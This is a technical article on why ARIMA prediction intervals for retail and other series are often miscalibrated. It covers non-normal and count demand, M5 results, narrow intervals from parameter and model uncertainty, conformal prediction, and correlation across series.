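Promotions cause a similar problem, except that the retailer knows the dates in advance. Kolassa points out that promotions affect the variance of demand as well as its average, and therefore the safety stock the retailer needs. A promotion indicator in a regression with ARIMA errors captures only the change in the average.

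Suppose sales average 100 in ordinary weeks, with a standard deviation of 10, and 150 in promotion weeks, with a standard deviation of 30. If one week in ten has a promotion, the fitted standard deviation is √(0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900), or 13.4. The 90% quantile for a promotion week is then 150 + 1.28 × 13.4 = 167, but it should be 188. A shop that stocks 167 units will run out in 28% of promotion weeks instead of 10%. If it stocks the 90% quantile of 117 units in ordinary weeks, it will run out only about 4% of the time, because 13.4 is too large for those weeks.

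### Zeros and two possible regimes

Sales cannot fall below zero, and for a slow-selling product zero is the most common value. A standard model for such data is the negative binomial distribution, which takes only whole, non-negative values and has a variance larger than its mean. The table compares its quantiles with those of a normal distribution for a product whose daily sales have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1.44. Under the negative binomial, this product sells nothing on 69% of days.

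| Level | Normal quantile | Negative binomial quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −1.75 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.21 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 1 |
| 97.5% | 2.95 | 4 |
| 99.5% | 3.69 | 7 |

Replacing the negative values with zero is an easy way to correct the two lowest quantiles, but it doesn't correct the highest ones. If the negative binomial is correct, sales exceed the normal distribution's 99.5% quantile on 3.6% of days, about seven times as often as they should.

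A distribution with a single peak also fails when outcomes cluster around two separate values. Suppose a shop sells about 140 units in weeks when a delivery arrives and about 60 when it does not, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case. Deliveries come half the time and follow no pattern. The ARIMA forecast is 100, with a standard deviation of 40.3. Its 50% interval runs from 73 to 127 and contains only 0.5% of outcomes, while its 80% interval contains 99%. A delivery indicator would solve the problem if the shop knew the schedule. Otherwise, the correct forecast has two peaks, which the formula cannot produce.

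### The M5 Uncertainty track

The largest test of such quantiles is the second track of the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 Walmart series used in the accuracy track (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The levels were 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%, which give the median and the limits of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals.

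The M5 organisers divided each series' pinball loss by the series' average past day-to-day change, averaged the results over the nine quantiles, and applied the accuracy track's revenue weights. Ziel (2021) reports in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that ARIMA was the best of the six benchmarks.

*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that came sixth out of 909, with an overall loss of 0.162, and gives its percentage improvement over ARIMA at each level of aggregation. The approximate ARIMA losses in the last column are calculated from those rounded percentages and average about 0.205. The winning entry's overall loss of 0.154 was therefore about 25% lower than ARIMA's.

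| Level of aggregation | Series | Sixth-placed entry's loss | Improvement over ARIMA | ARIMA's loss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.081 | 49% | 0.16 |
| State | 3 | 0.097 | 34% | 0.15 |
| Store | 10 | 0.119 | 27% | 0.16 |
| Category | 3 | 0.102 | 31% | 0.15 |
| Department | 7 | 0.121 | 28% | 0.17 |
| State and category | 9 | 0.120 | 29% | 0.17 |
| State and department | 21 | 0.142 | 30% | 0.20 |
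| Store and category | 30 | 0.141 | 21% | 0.18 |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.175 | 13% | 0.20 |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.304 | 6% | 0.32 |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.274 | 8% | 0.30 |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 13% | 0.30 |

The competition's sixth-placed entry was the most accurate at the bottom level. According to Ziel, the best entries improved on ARIMA by around 12% at that level.

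ARIMA lost by the widest margin on total sales, the opposite of what the normal assumption alone would produce. Total sales add up thousands of products, so their distribution should be close to normal. The main reason for the loss is probably that ARIMA's forecasts were centred in the wrong place, which shifts all nine quantiles and raises the loss at each one. De Rezende and colleagues adjusted their forecasts for the weekday, the month, holidays such as Easter, and the days when each state paid out food assistance. The M5 scores therefore measure the whole forecast and can't be used to isolate the error caused by assuming normality.

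Other evidence from the competition better isolates the shape of the distribution. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, multiplied their median forecast by a separate factor for each quantile, choosing the factors that minimised the loss on the last 28 days of known sales. For individual products in individual stores, the 2.5% quantile was 0.055 times the median and the 97.5% quantile was 3.5 times the median. A symmetric distribution with the same median and 97.5% quantile would have a 2.5% quantile of −1.5 times the median. For total sales, the factors were 0.922 and 1.078, but the team had assumed symmetry at that level.

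### Kolassa's objection and his surprise

Kolassa objected to the competition's benchmarks because ARIMA and exponential smoothing derived their quantiles from a normal distribution. He wrote that this formula "does not even make sense for count data", since it gives fractional and negative sales. He therefore scored six alternatives designed for counts. Two used the quantiles of each product's past sales, one across all days and the other separately for each weekday. The other four fitted count distributions to the whole history.

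At product-store level, past quantiles by weekday had a loss of 0.310 and simple past quantiles 0.312. The four fitted distributions ranged from 0.312 to 0.360. All were competitive with the top 50 entries, but Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA still appeared better when he compared them with the organisers' chart. The calculated ARIMA loss of about 0.303 supports his reading, though it is only about 2% lower than that of his best benchmark.

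His benchmarks treat sales as counts but, unlike ARIMA, don't follow changes in sales over time. His explanation was that following these changes may matter more. Higher up the hierarchy, where sales behave more like continuous data, his benchmarks did much worse. For total sales, simple quantiles of past sales had a loss of 0.501, about three times ARIMA's.

Ziel's results fit this explanation. Ziel's models do both, using recent sales, averages across products and stores, and the day of the week to predict the parameters of a count distribution. At product-store level, ARIMA had an average loss of 0.2299 on Ziel's measure, which is not comparable with the competition scores above. The negative binomial version's loss was 0.2105, or 8% lower, with most of the gain at the 50% and 75% levels.

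Ziel gave seven distributions the same predictors, so the differences in their losses show the effect of shape alone. The losses ranged from 0.2105 to 0.2388, and two of the seven distributions did worse than ARIMA. A count distribution of the wrong shape can therefore produce a higher loss than a normal one.

Better quantiles may also have little practical value for slow-selling products, because two different quantiles will often lead a shop to order the same single pack. Kolassa notes that of 929 products at one European retailer, only 18% could be ordered individually, and the most common pack size was 12. Up to 90% of his 97.5% quantile forecasts for M5 were six units or fewer, depending on the method.

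### A harder test with more zeros

ARIMA's narrow advantage over past quantiles did not carry over to online retail. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2023) scores 10% and 90% quantile forecasts for 17,926 daily sales series from an Indonesian e-commerce company, grouped by how regular the parent product's sales were. Its ARIMA forecasts use fable's default settings. The direct model in the last column uses LightGBM, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, to forecast each quantile separately.

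| Sales pattern | ARIMA | Historical average with symmetric spread | Past quantiles | Direct quantile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.229 | 0.196 |
| Erratic | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.238 | 0.207 |
| Lumpy | 0.528 | 0.490 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Intermittent | 0.604 | 0.515 | 0.180 | 0.174 |

The second and third methods both assume that sales do not change over time, so they differ mainly in the shape of the distribution. Using the actual distribution of past sales reduces the loss by 36% for smooth series and 65% for intermittent ones. ARIMA's ability to follow changes brings no benefit here, since ARIMA does slightly worse than the historical average in all four groups.

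For a product that sells one unit on 4% of days and none on the others, the true 10% and 90% quantiles are both zero. The normal formula gives −0.21 and 0.29, which raises the average pinball loss from 0.020 to 0.039.

Differences in the data and the weighting may explain why ARIMA did better in M5. More than 99% of the company's series were lumpy or intermittent. The lumpy series had no sales on about 90% of days and the intermittent series on about 96%, compared with 61% and 75% in M5. M5 also gave more weight to products with high revenue, which tend to sell more often, whereas Long and colleagues weighted every series equally. The normal formula may be tolerable for a supermarket's main products but very poor for an online shop's slowest-selling ones.

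### Transforming the data

The easiest fix is to model the logarithm of the series and convert the quantiles back, as Hyndman and Khandakar did for visitors to Australia. Taking logarithms preserves the order of values, so the exponential of the 90% quantile of log sales is the 90% quantile of sales. Suppose the forecast for log sales is log 100, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for sales then runs from 56 (100 / 1.8) to 180 (100 × 1.8). This interval cannot include negative values and is skewed to the right, and its width grows in proportion to the level.

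The Box-Cox transformation, $(y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, generalises the log transformation. It leaves the shape of the data unchanged when $\lambda = 1$ and approaches the logarithm as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The auto.arima function accepts $\lambda$ as an option.

Hitchcock points out that the converted point forecast is the median rather than the mean. In the example the mean is 104.6, so a planner who added up the medians for many such products would underestimate expected total sales by about 4%.

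The errors must still be normal with constant variance on the transformed scale, so series with both calm and turbulent periods remain a problem. Transformations also don't solve the problem of frequent zeros. The logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding 1 to every value avoids that, but if 70% of sales are zero, 70% of the transformed values are still identical, and no such transformation can make their distribution normal.

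### Resampling past errors

The software can simulate thousands of future paths, drawing errors at random from the model's own past errors instead of from a normal distribution, and read the quantiles from the results. R's forecast function offers this for ARIMA models. The one-step distribution can then be skewed, fat-tailed or two-peaked if the past errors were.

Estimating extreme quantiles by resampling past errors requires a long history. With 54 past errors, as in the electricity example, the next error has a 1 in 55 chance, or 1.8%, of being larger than all of them. A 99.5% quantile for the next value, resampled from those errors, can be no higher than the point forecast plus the largest error, so outcomes would exceed it at least 1.8% of the time instead of 0.5%.

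Resampling also mixes errors from calm and turbulent periods, or from promotion and ordinary weeks, so the spread still does not respond to current conditions. It can also still produce impossible values for count data. If a product's forecast has always been 0.6, adding its past errors gives whole numbers of sales, but if the forecast then rises to 1.1, the same errors give sales of 0.5, 1.5 and so on, and never zero.

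### Letting the variance change

GARCH models, widely used in finance, add an equation for the variance of the next error:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

With $\omega = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the long-run variance is 0.1 / (1 − 0.1 − 0.8) = 1. If an error of 4 occurs when the variance is 1, the next day's variance is 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.5, and the 95% interval widens from ±1.96 to ±3.10. The extra variance then shrinks by 10% a day on average.

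A GARCH model addresses the volatile market, but the interval widens only after the first large shock. A basic GARCH model does not widen the interval ahead of a scheduled promotion, and with normal shocks its one-step distribution is still symmetric. Estimating the variance equation also requires a long series. Automatic ARIMA does not fit GARCH models, so an analyst has to use other software and decide whether to keep the orders that auto.arima selected under constant variance.

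### Modelling counts

Count models replace the normal distribution with one that produces only non-negative whole numbers. De Rezende and colleagues combined a negative binomial distribution with exponential smoothing. Their model predicts the mean for the next day, draws a sales figure from the distribution, updates the mean and repeats. They simulated 10,000 paths this way and took the quantiles from them. The forecast distribution is skewed when sales are low, and its variance rises in proportion to the mean, so an expected surge in sales widens the interval.

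One model keeps the ratio of variance to mean fixed. Ziel considers it unrealistic to assume the same dispersion across dates, products and stores, and lets the predictors affect a second parameter of the distribution. That adds a risk of overfitting, because any error in the predicted mean also distorts the estimated variance.

The right distribution depends on the level of aggregation. De Rezende and colleagues found the negative binomial less suitable for the higher levels of M5. When Kolassa fitted count distributions to those series, two of his four methods had losses above 3 for total sales, possibly because the estimation became numerically unstable. An automatic procedure for mixed data would need a rule for when to switch distributions.

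### Forecasting the quantiles directly

Direct quantile regression assumes no distribution and fits a model for each quantile by minimising that quantile's pinball loss. Unlike maximising the likelihood, this targets the quantile that the user wants. Regressors can affect each quantile differently, so a promotion can raise the 90% quantile by more than the median. In Long and colleagues' test, the direct models were best or close to best in every group.

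The direct approach needed a separate model for each quantile and each day of the horizon, and training took almost 87 hours for the erratic series alone. It took up to 1,900 times as long as an approach that forecast average sales for groups of similar products, divided these forecasts among the individual products and assumed a negative binomial distribution. With a simple linear regression, the faster approach scored between 0.174 and 0.225. It was 9% worse than the direct models for smooth and erratic series, 4% worse for lumpy ones and equally good for intermittent ones. Most of the improvement over ARIMA therefore did not require direct quantile regression.

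Separately fitted quantiles can also be inconsistent. For example, a 90% quantile of 12 and a 95% quantile of 11 cannot both be right. Ziel notes that deriving all the quantiles from one distribution avoids this. Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate as well, because only one observation in 200 should exceed the 99.5% quantile, and a single series rarely has enough such observations. Models that fit quantiles separately are therefore usually fitted to many series at once, which automatic ARIMA cannot do.

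## Why the prediction intervals are usually too narrow

The interval formula for an ARIMA forecast allows for the random errors still to come and treats everything else as known. Its intervals therefore tend to contain fewer outcomes than they should, even when the errors are normal. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a copy of a post by Hyndman, lists four sources of uncertainty:

- the random errors in future periods
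- the estimated coefficients, including any drift
- the choice of model, which for automatic ARIMA means the orders
- the possibility that the process behind the past data will not continue

Standard ARIMA intervals account only for the random errors. If the model has regressors, the intervals also leave out uncertainty about the regressors' future values. Nixtla gives this kind of reason when it warns StatsForecast users that most prediction intervals are too narrow.

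### Estimating the coefficients

In a random walk with drift, or ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, each value equals the previous one plus a constant $c$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If $c$ is known, the forecast error $h$ steps ahead is the sum of $h$ independent random errors, so its variance is $h\sigma^2$.

In practice the program estimates $c$ by the average change, $\hat{c} = (y_T - y_1)/(T-1)$. This estimate averages $T-1$ changes, so its variance is $\sigma^2/(T-1)$. The forecast adds $\hat{c}$ once for each step, which multiplies any mistake in it by $h$:

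$$y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h} = \varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h} + h\,(c - \hat{c})$$

The mistake in $\hat{c}$ comes from past errors, which are independent of the future ones, so the variances add up:

$$h\sigma^2 + \frac{h^2\sigma^2}{T-1} = h\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{h}{T-1}\right)$$

Hyndman's example has 50 observations, an error standard deviation of 4 and forecasts up to 40 steps ahead. The table shows the 95% intervals from the two formulas, assuming the standard deviation is known.

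| Steps ahead | Half-width, drift treated as known | Half-width, drift estimated | Actual coverage of the narrower interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 92.6% |
| 40 | 49.6 | 66.8 | 85.4% |

At 40 steps, the interval should be 35% wider to account for uncertainty in the drift. In R, forecasts from Arima and auto.arima ignore this uncertainty, while those from rwf, a function for random walks, include it. In the electricity model, the coefficients imply a standard error for the drift of about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 80 billion over ten years. Including it would increase the half-width of the 95% interval for 2013 from 358 billion to about 390 billion kilowatt-hours.

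Most ARIMA models have no such exact formula, so researchers measure the effect by simulation. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, generated series of 120 values from an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.85 and normal errors, then fitted the correct model. The fitted model's 80% intervals covered 79% of outcomes one step ahead and 74% ten steps ahead. They attribute the shortfall to bias, since estimates of a high autoregressive coefficient tend to be too low in short series. If the estimate is 0.82 instead of 0.85, shocks fade too quickly in the fitted model, and its long-horizon intervals are 8% too narrow.

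The effect on coverage is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the series. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, considers it small compared with the effect of model uncertainty, except in series of fewer than about 50 observations.

### Choosing the orders

Peter Ellis measures how much choosing the ARIMA orders from the data worsens prediction intervals in *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016). Ellis simulated 10,000 series of 100 values from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with both coefficients equal to 0.5, then used the first 90 values of each series for fitting and the last 10 for testing.

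When Ellis supplied the true orders and R estimated only the coefficients, the 80% and 95% intervals covered just under 80% and 95% of outcomes. Coverage was noticeably lower when auto.arima chose the orders, and it fell further as the horizon lengthened from one step to ten. These conditions were favourable, because the data came from an ARIMA process that never changed.

Ellis suspects that the main cause is the number of differences the program chooses, and a simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a series is a random walk with an error standard deviation of 1, but the program chooses d = 0 and fits an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. The random walk's forecast variance grows by 1 with every step, while the autoregression's forecast variance levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.3.

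| Steps ahead | Correct standard deviation | Standard deviation with d = 0 | Coverage of its 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.15 | 62% |
| 40 | 6.32 | 2.29 | 36% |

The table assumes that the interval has the right centre, but the autoregression also pulls the forecast back towards a mean that the series doesn't have, which lowers coverage further.

Lee and Scholtes simulated this mistake and its opposite. The table gives the coverage of standard 80% intervals, again with 120 observations and normal errors.

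| True process | Fitted model | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, one lag | One lag | 79% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Autoregression, one lag | Three lags | 78% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Autoregression, one lag | Random walk | 80% | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| Random walk | Autoregression, one lag | 78% | 75% | 73% | 67% |

Two unnecessary lags hardly affect coverage, but the wrong order of differencing, d, makes a large difference by the tenth forecast step. Intervals are too narrow when d is too low, and the KPSS test in auto.arima tends to leave ambiguous series undifferenced.

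Searching over many models also makes past errors look too small. The model with the best score wins partly because it happened to fit the noise, and the program estimates the variance from that model's errors. Chatfield calls it illogical to admit ignorance by searching a wide class of models and then forecast as if the chosen model had been known all along.

### Coverage on real series

freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) reports Ellis's test of auto.arima on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The 95% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the 80% intervals covered 74%. For ETS the figures were 90% and 75%.

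A more pessimistic result that is often quoted is for exponential smoothing, not ARIMA. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2002) presents an automatic procedure for choosing ETS models. According to Hyndman's post, nominal 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of held-out values. Ellis's figure for ETS is above that range, so the size of the shortfall depends on the data and the software version.

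The M3 test is weak evidence that prediction intervals improve at longer horizons. Coverage was generally better for series with longer forecast periods, which seems to contradict the simulation, but this comparison mixes the effects of horizon and data type. M3 required 18 forecasts from each monthly series and only 6 from each yearly one, and the monthly series usually have more observations.

Real series can also change after the forecast date, and no calculation based on past data alone can rule this out. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, a 95% interval that was previously correct covers only 67% of outcomes one step ahead.

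### When the intervals are too wide

A change in the past can have the opposite effect. Suppose a series follows a random walk whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, but one of its 50 recorded changes was a jump of 100, caused by a reform that will not be repeated. The estimated variance is then

$$\frac{49 \times 10^2 + 100^2}{50} = 298$$

This gives a standard deviation of 17.3. The 80% interval for the next value is 73% too wide and covers 97% of outcomes, as long as nothing similar happens again. An unnecessary difference can also make intervals too wide, as in the third row of Lee and Scholtes's results.

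Prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, but not always. On nine real exchange-rate series, Lee and Scholtes found that 80% intervals from a one-lag autoregression covered between 76% and 83% of outcomes one month ahead. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) used AutoARIMA to forecast more than 3,000 monthly sales series 12 months ahead, and the ordinary 90% intervals met their coverage target.

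### Bootstrapping with a new search

The most direct repair is to repeat the whole procedure on artificial data and see how much the forecasts vary:

1. Run automatic ARIMA on the real series and keep the model's past errors.
2. Draw errors at random from that set and feed them through the model to create an artificial history.
3. Run the automatic search on the artificial history, which may produce different orders and will produce different coefficients.
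4. Apply the new model to the real series and simulate one future path.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times, then read the quantiles from the paths.

The bootstrap option in R's forecast function skips steps 2 and 3, so it can correct only the shape of the error distribution. In Ellis's M3 test, this option slightly reduced coverage, to 86% for the 95% intervals and 70% for the 80% intervals. Ellis did not test the full procedure, so this result is not evidence against it.

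Hyndman writes that forecasters almost never run such simulations because they take too long. At 0.24 seconds per search, the time reported earlier for one non-seasonal series, 1,000 searches take four minutes. Doing this for every M3 series would take about 200 hours on one processor, and seasonal models would take longer.

The bootstrap also understates uncertainty about differencing, and this matters most at long horizons. It generates all its artificial histories from the first model, so if the program wrongly chose d = 0, every history is stationary and the new searches will mostly choose d = 0 again.

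### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian forecast replaces the single set of estimated coefficients with a distribution of plausible ones. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, draw an error variance at random, then a set of coefficients centred on the maximum likelihood estimates, and use both to simulate future values. Many repetitions give a predictive distribution that accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients and the variance.

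The method was tested on data simulated from the additive Holt-Winters model. This is an exponential smoothing model with trend and seasonal components, and it is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model. The table gives coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, averaged over all horizons and the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals.

| Data | Observations | Standard formula | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
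| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

The gain is largest for short series, where the coefficients are least certain. Even in 1997 the method took less than a minute per series on an ordinary computer. But Snyder and colleagues always fitted the right model, so they did not test what happens when the orders are wrong.

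### Averaging over models

Uncertainty about the model can enter the forecast through a weighted mixture of several models' predictive distributions. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the mixture has mean $\bar{\mu}$, its variance is

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

The second term measures how much the models disagree, which a single model cannot show. For electricity generation in 2004, the ARIMA model forecasts 3,969 with a standard deviation of 48, and the ETS model forecasts 3,900 with a standard deviation of 101. With equal weights, the mixture has a mean of 3,934.5 and a standard deviation of 86. Disagreement between the models accounts for 16% of the mixture's variance.

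Disagreement between models can account for most of the uncertainty in a forecast. Chatfield describes how Draper compared ten econometric models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the overall predictive variance came from the uncertainty that remained after a model was selected, which is the only part analysts usually report.

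Draper's method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model by its probability given the data. AICc can provide rough weights only for ARIMA models with the same differencing, so a forecaster averaging over different values of d needs another way to weight the models.

Ellis tried a cruder combination, taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit from auto.arima and ETS. On M3, the resulting 95% intervals covered 94% of outcomes and the 80% intervals covered 83%. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (Ellis, 2016) extended the test to the first M competition and 1,311 tourism series. The rule worked well for 95% intervals on seasonal data, but its 80% intervals were too wide for the seasonal series in M3 and the tourism data. For non-seasonal series, both levels were still too narrow. The rule also becomes less reliable as forecasters add models, because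 one bad model can make the interval uselessly wide.

### Using past forecast errors

All these methods derive the interval from a model. Lee and Scholtes instead use the errors of past forecasts. They fit a model to 30 consecutive observations, forecast up to ten steps ahead and record the errors, then move the window forward by one observation and repeat. With 120 observations, this yields 90 errors one step ahead and 81 errors ten steps ahead. The interval for a new forecast comes from the distribution of past errors at the same horizon.

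The errors of past forecasts already include the effects of poorly estimated coefficients and a wrong model. They also include the effects of the order search if the program repeats it in each window. Lee and Scholtes prove that when the series is stationary and its long-run averages converge, coverage approaches the right level on average, however wrong the model is. The proof requires a window of fixed length. With a growing window, early forecasts use less data than the current one, so their errors are not comparable.

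In the simulations, when the fitted model was wrong, intervals based on the mean and standard deviation of past errors came closer to the 80% coverage target than those from the standard formula. Ten-step coverage fell from 92% to 77% for the random walk fitted to a stationary series, and rose from 67% to 73% for the autoregression fitted to a random walk. When the model was right, ten-step coverage was 74% with either method.

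Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps. Seasonal data may need many more, since a window of 30 months leaves only 18 values after one seasonal difference. The intervals also describe average conditions, so they don't widen when the series becomes volatile.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past forecast errors, but sets the interval's width by a rule with a coverage guarantee. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster sets aside some data and ranks the absolute forecast errors on it from smallest to largest. With 39 errors, the half-width of a 90% interval is the 36th smallest. If the next absolute error is equally likely to take any of the 40 possible places in the ranking, the interval has a probability of at least 36/40, or 90%, of containing the next value.

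This argument requires at least 9 errors for a 90% interval and at least 19 for a 95% interval. The errors must also be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. They need not be normal, and the model need not be correct.

Forecast errors from a time series rarely meet this condition. The errors of two-step forecasts made in consecutive months are correlated because they share a random shock, and large errors often come in clusters. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) points out that the intervals can then be too wide in stable periods and too narrow in volatile ones.

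How much coverage an interval loses depends on how the series departs from exchangeability. In the simulations of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), split conformal intervals covered close to their 90% target for three stationary processes, including a GARCH process. When the forecasting model developed a new systematic error, coverage fell to about 84%.

Adaptive conformal methods respond to such misses by changing the width of later intervals. One of them updates the miss rate it aims for, $\alpha_t$, after each outcome:

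$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the rate used for the next interval from 10% to 5.5%, which widens that interval. Each success then raises the rate by half a percentage point.

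Adding up the updates over $N$ forecasts shows why the average comes out right:

$$\text{average miss rate} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma N}$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ then rises. This keeps $\alpha_t$ from falling below −0.045. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.10, the miss rate over 120 forecasts can exceed 10% by at most 0.145 / (0.05 × 120), or 2.4 percentage points, for any data.

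### What the guarantees cover

In the R package *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) set out what each kind of method guarantees. PID control adjusts the interval's width directly, using both recent and accumulated misses. AcMCP, a version of PID control, also models the correlation between overlapping multi-step errors.

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | At least the stated coverage, for any sample size | Exchangeable errors |
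| Weighted split conformal | The same if errors are exchangeable, otherwise a limit on the shortfall | Weights fixed without looking at the data |
| Adaptive conformal | Long-run average coverage one step ahead; none established for longer horizons | Infinite and empty intervals allowed |
| PID control and AcMCP | Long-run average coverage at each horizon | Bounded errors and a strong enough correction for accumulated misses |

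For dependent data, the available guarantee usually applies to long-run average coverage, not to a particular forecast or year. A useless method that issued an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the rest of the time would also have 90% coverage in the long run. Studies therefore often use the Winkler score, which takes the width of the interval and adds a penalty for each miss. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside.

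Sabashvili used this score to compare conformal methods on AutoARIMA forecasts. A split conformal method with a separate width for each horizon scored best, followed by the ordinary ARIMA intervals and then the adaptive conformal method. The differences became statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series. They may also partly reflect the software, because the two conformal methods used R's forecast package and the ordinary intervals came from StatsForecast. StatsForecast's own conformal option and two other conformal methods fell short of 90% coverage on the same task, so using a conformal method does not guarantee better intervals.

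None of the guarantees in the table covers a whole path of forecasts. Sabashvili also tested a method designed to cover the whole path. It treats each series as one exchangeable unit and divides the permitted 10% miss rate equally among the 12 months, so each month needs a 99.2% interval. Calibrating an interval at that level takes at least 119 errors, so the method pools errors from many series, which it assumes are similar and independent of one another.

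## What separate models miss when series are correlated

Automatic ARIMA fits each series on its own. If a company forecasts ten products this way, the models don't use any information that one product's past contains about another product's future. They also don't provide a joint distribution, so even if every marginal distribution is exactly right, the company can't tell from the forecasts how likely several products are to sell more than expected at the same time.

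### Information in other series

Suppose a shop's weekly sales depend on how busy its website was the week before:

$$y_t = 100 + 0.8\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the previous week's website traffic, measured from its average, with a standard deviation of 10. The error $e_t$ has a standard deviation of 6, and both are independent from week to week. Sales then have a standard deviation of √(0.8² × 10² + 6²) = 10, and past sales don't help predict future ones. The best ARIMA model of sales alone forecasts 100 every week, with a 95% interval of ±19.6. A model that also uses last week's traffic has an interval of ±11.8.

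Both intervals cover 95% of outcomes, so a coverage check would not reveal that the ARIMA interval is 67% wider than necessary. The advantage lasts only one week, because sales two weeks ahead depend on next week's traffic, which neither model can predict.

An analyst who suspected the link could supply lagged traffic to auto.arima as a regressor. But with ten series, there are 90 possible links at each lag, and auto.arima does not search for them.

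Recent tests suggest that the benefit of using other series varies widely. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tests Amazon's pretrained forecasting model of the same name on fev-bench, a benchmark with 100 tasks. Giving the model related series and regressors raised its average improvement over seasonal naive by 4.1 percentage points. An earlier report on the model, *Chronos-2* (2025), found that regressors clearly helped, but that forecasting several target series together brought only modest gains.

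*Falcon-X* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports that Chronos-2 performed almost the same on another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, without sharing information between series. Most GIFT-Eval tasks are univariate, so this is weak evidence about linked series. The Falcon-X model was more accurate on multivariate tasks when it used the other series.

### Ten correlated series

Suppose ten shops share a warehouse. Each shop's demand next week has a forecast of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and these marginal forecasts are correct. The errors of any two shops have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the same weather affects them all. For $n$ series with standard deviation $\sigma$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

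$$n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term adds the ten variances, which gives 10 × 100 = 1,000. The second adds the covariances, which gives 10 × 9 × 0.3 × 100 = 2,700. The standard deviation of total demand is √3,700 = 60.8. A planner who assumed independence would leave out the covariances and get √1,000 = 31.6. A planner who added the ten shops' quantiles would in effect use a standard deviation of 100, which is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated.

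With normal errors, the 95% interval for the total should be ±119 units. Assuming independence gives ±62 units, which is only 1.02 times the true standard deviation and so covers about 69% of outcomes.

If each unit of unmet demand costs the warehouse 39 euros and each leftover unit costs 1 euro, the warehouse should stock the 97.5% quantile of total demand.

| Method | Standard deviation used | Stock | Actual chance of running out | Expected cost (euros) |
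|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31.6 | 1,062 | 15.4% | 257 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 60.8 | 1,119 | 2.5% | 142 |
| Adding the shops' quantiles | 100 | 1,196 | 0.06% | 196 |

All three methods start from the same correct forecasts for the shops, but assuming independence raises the expected cost by 81%, and summing the shops' quantiles raises it by 38%. A grid operator makes the same calculation when deciding how much reserve capacity to hold against a combined shortfall from ten wind farms.

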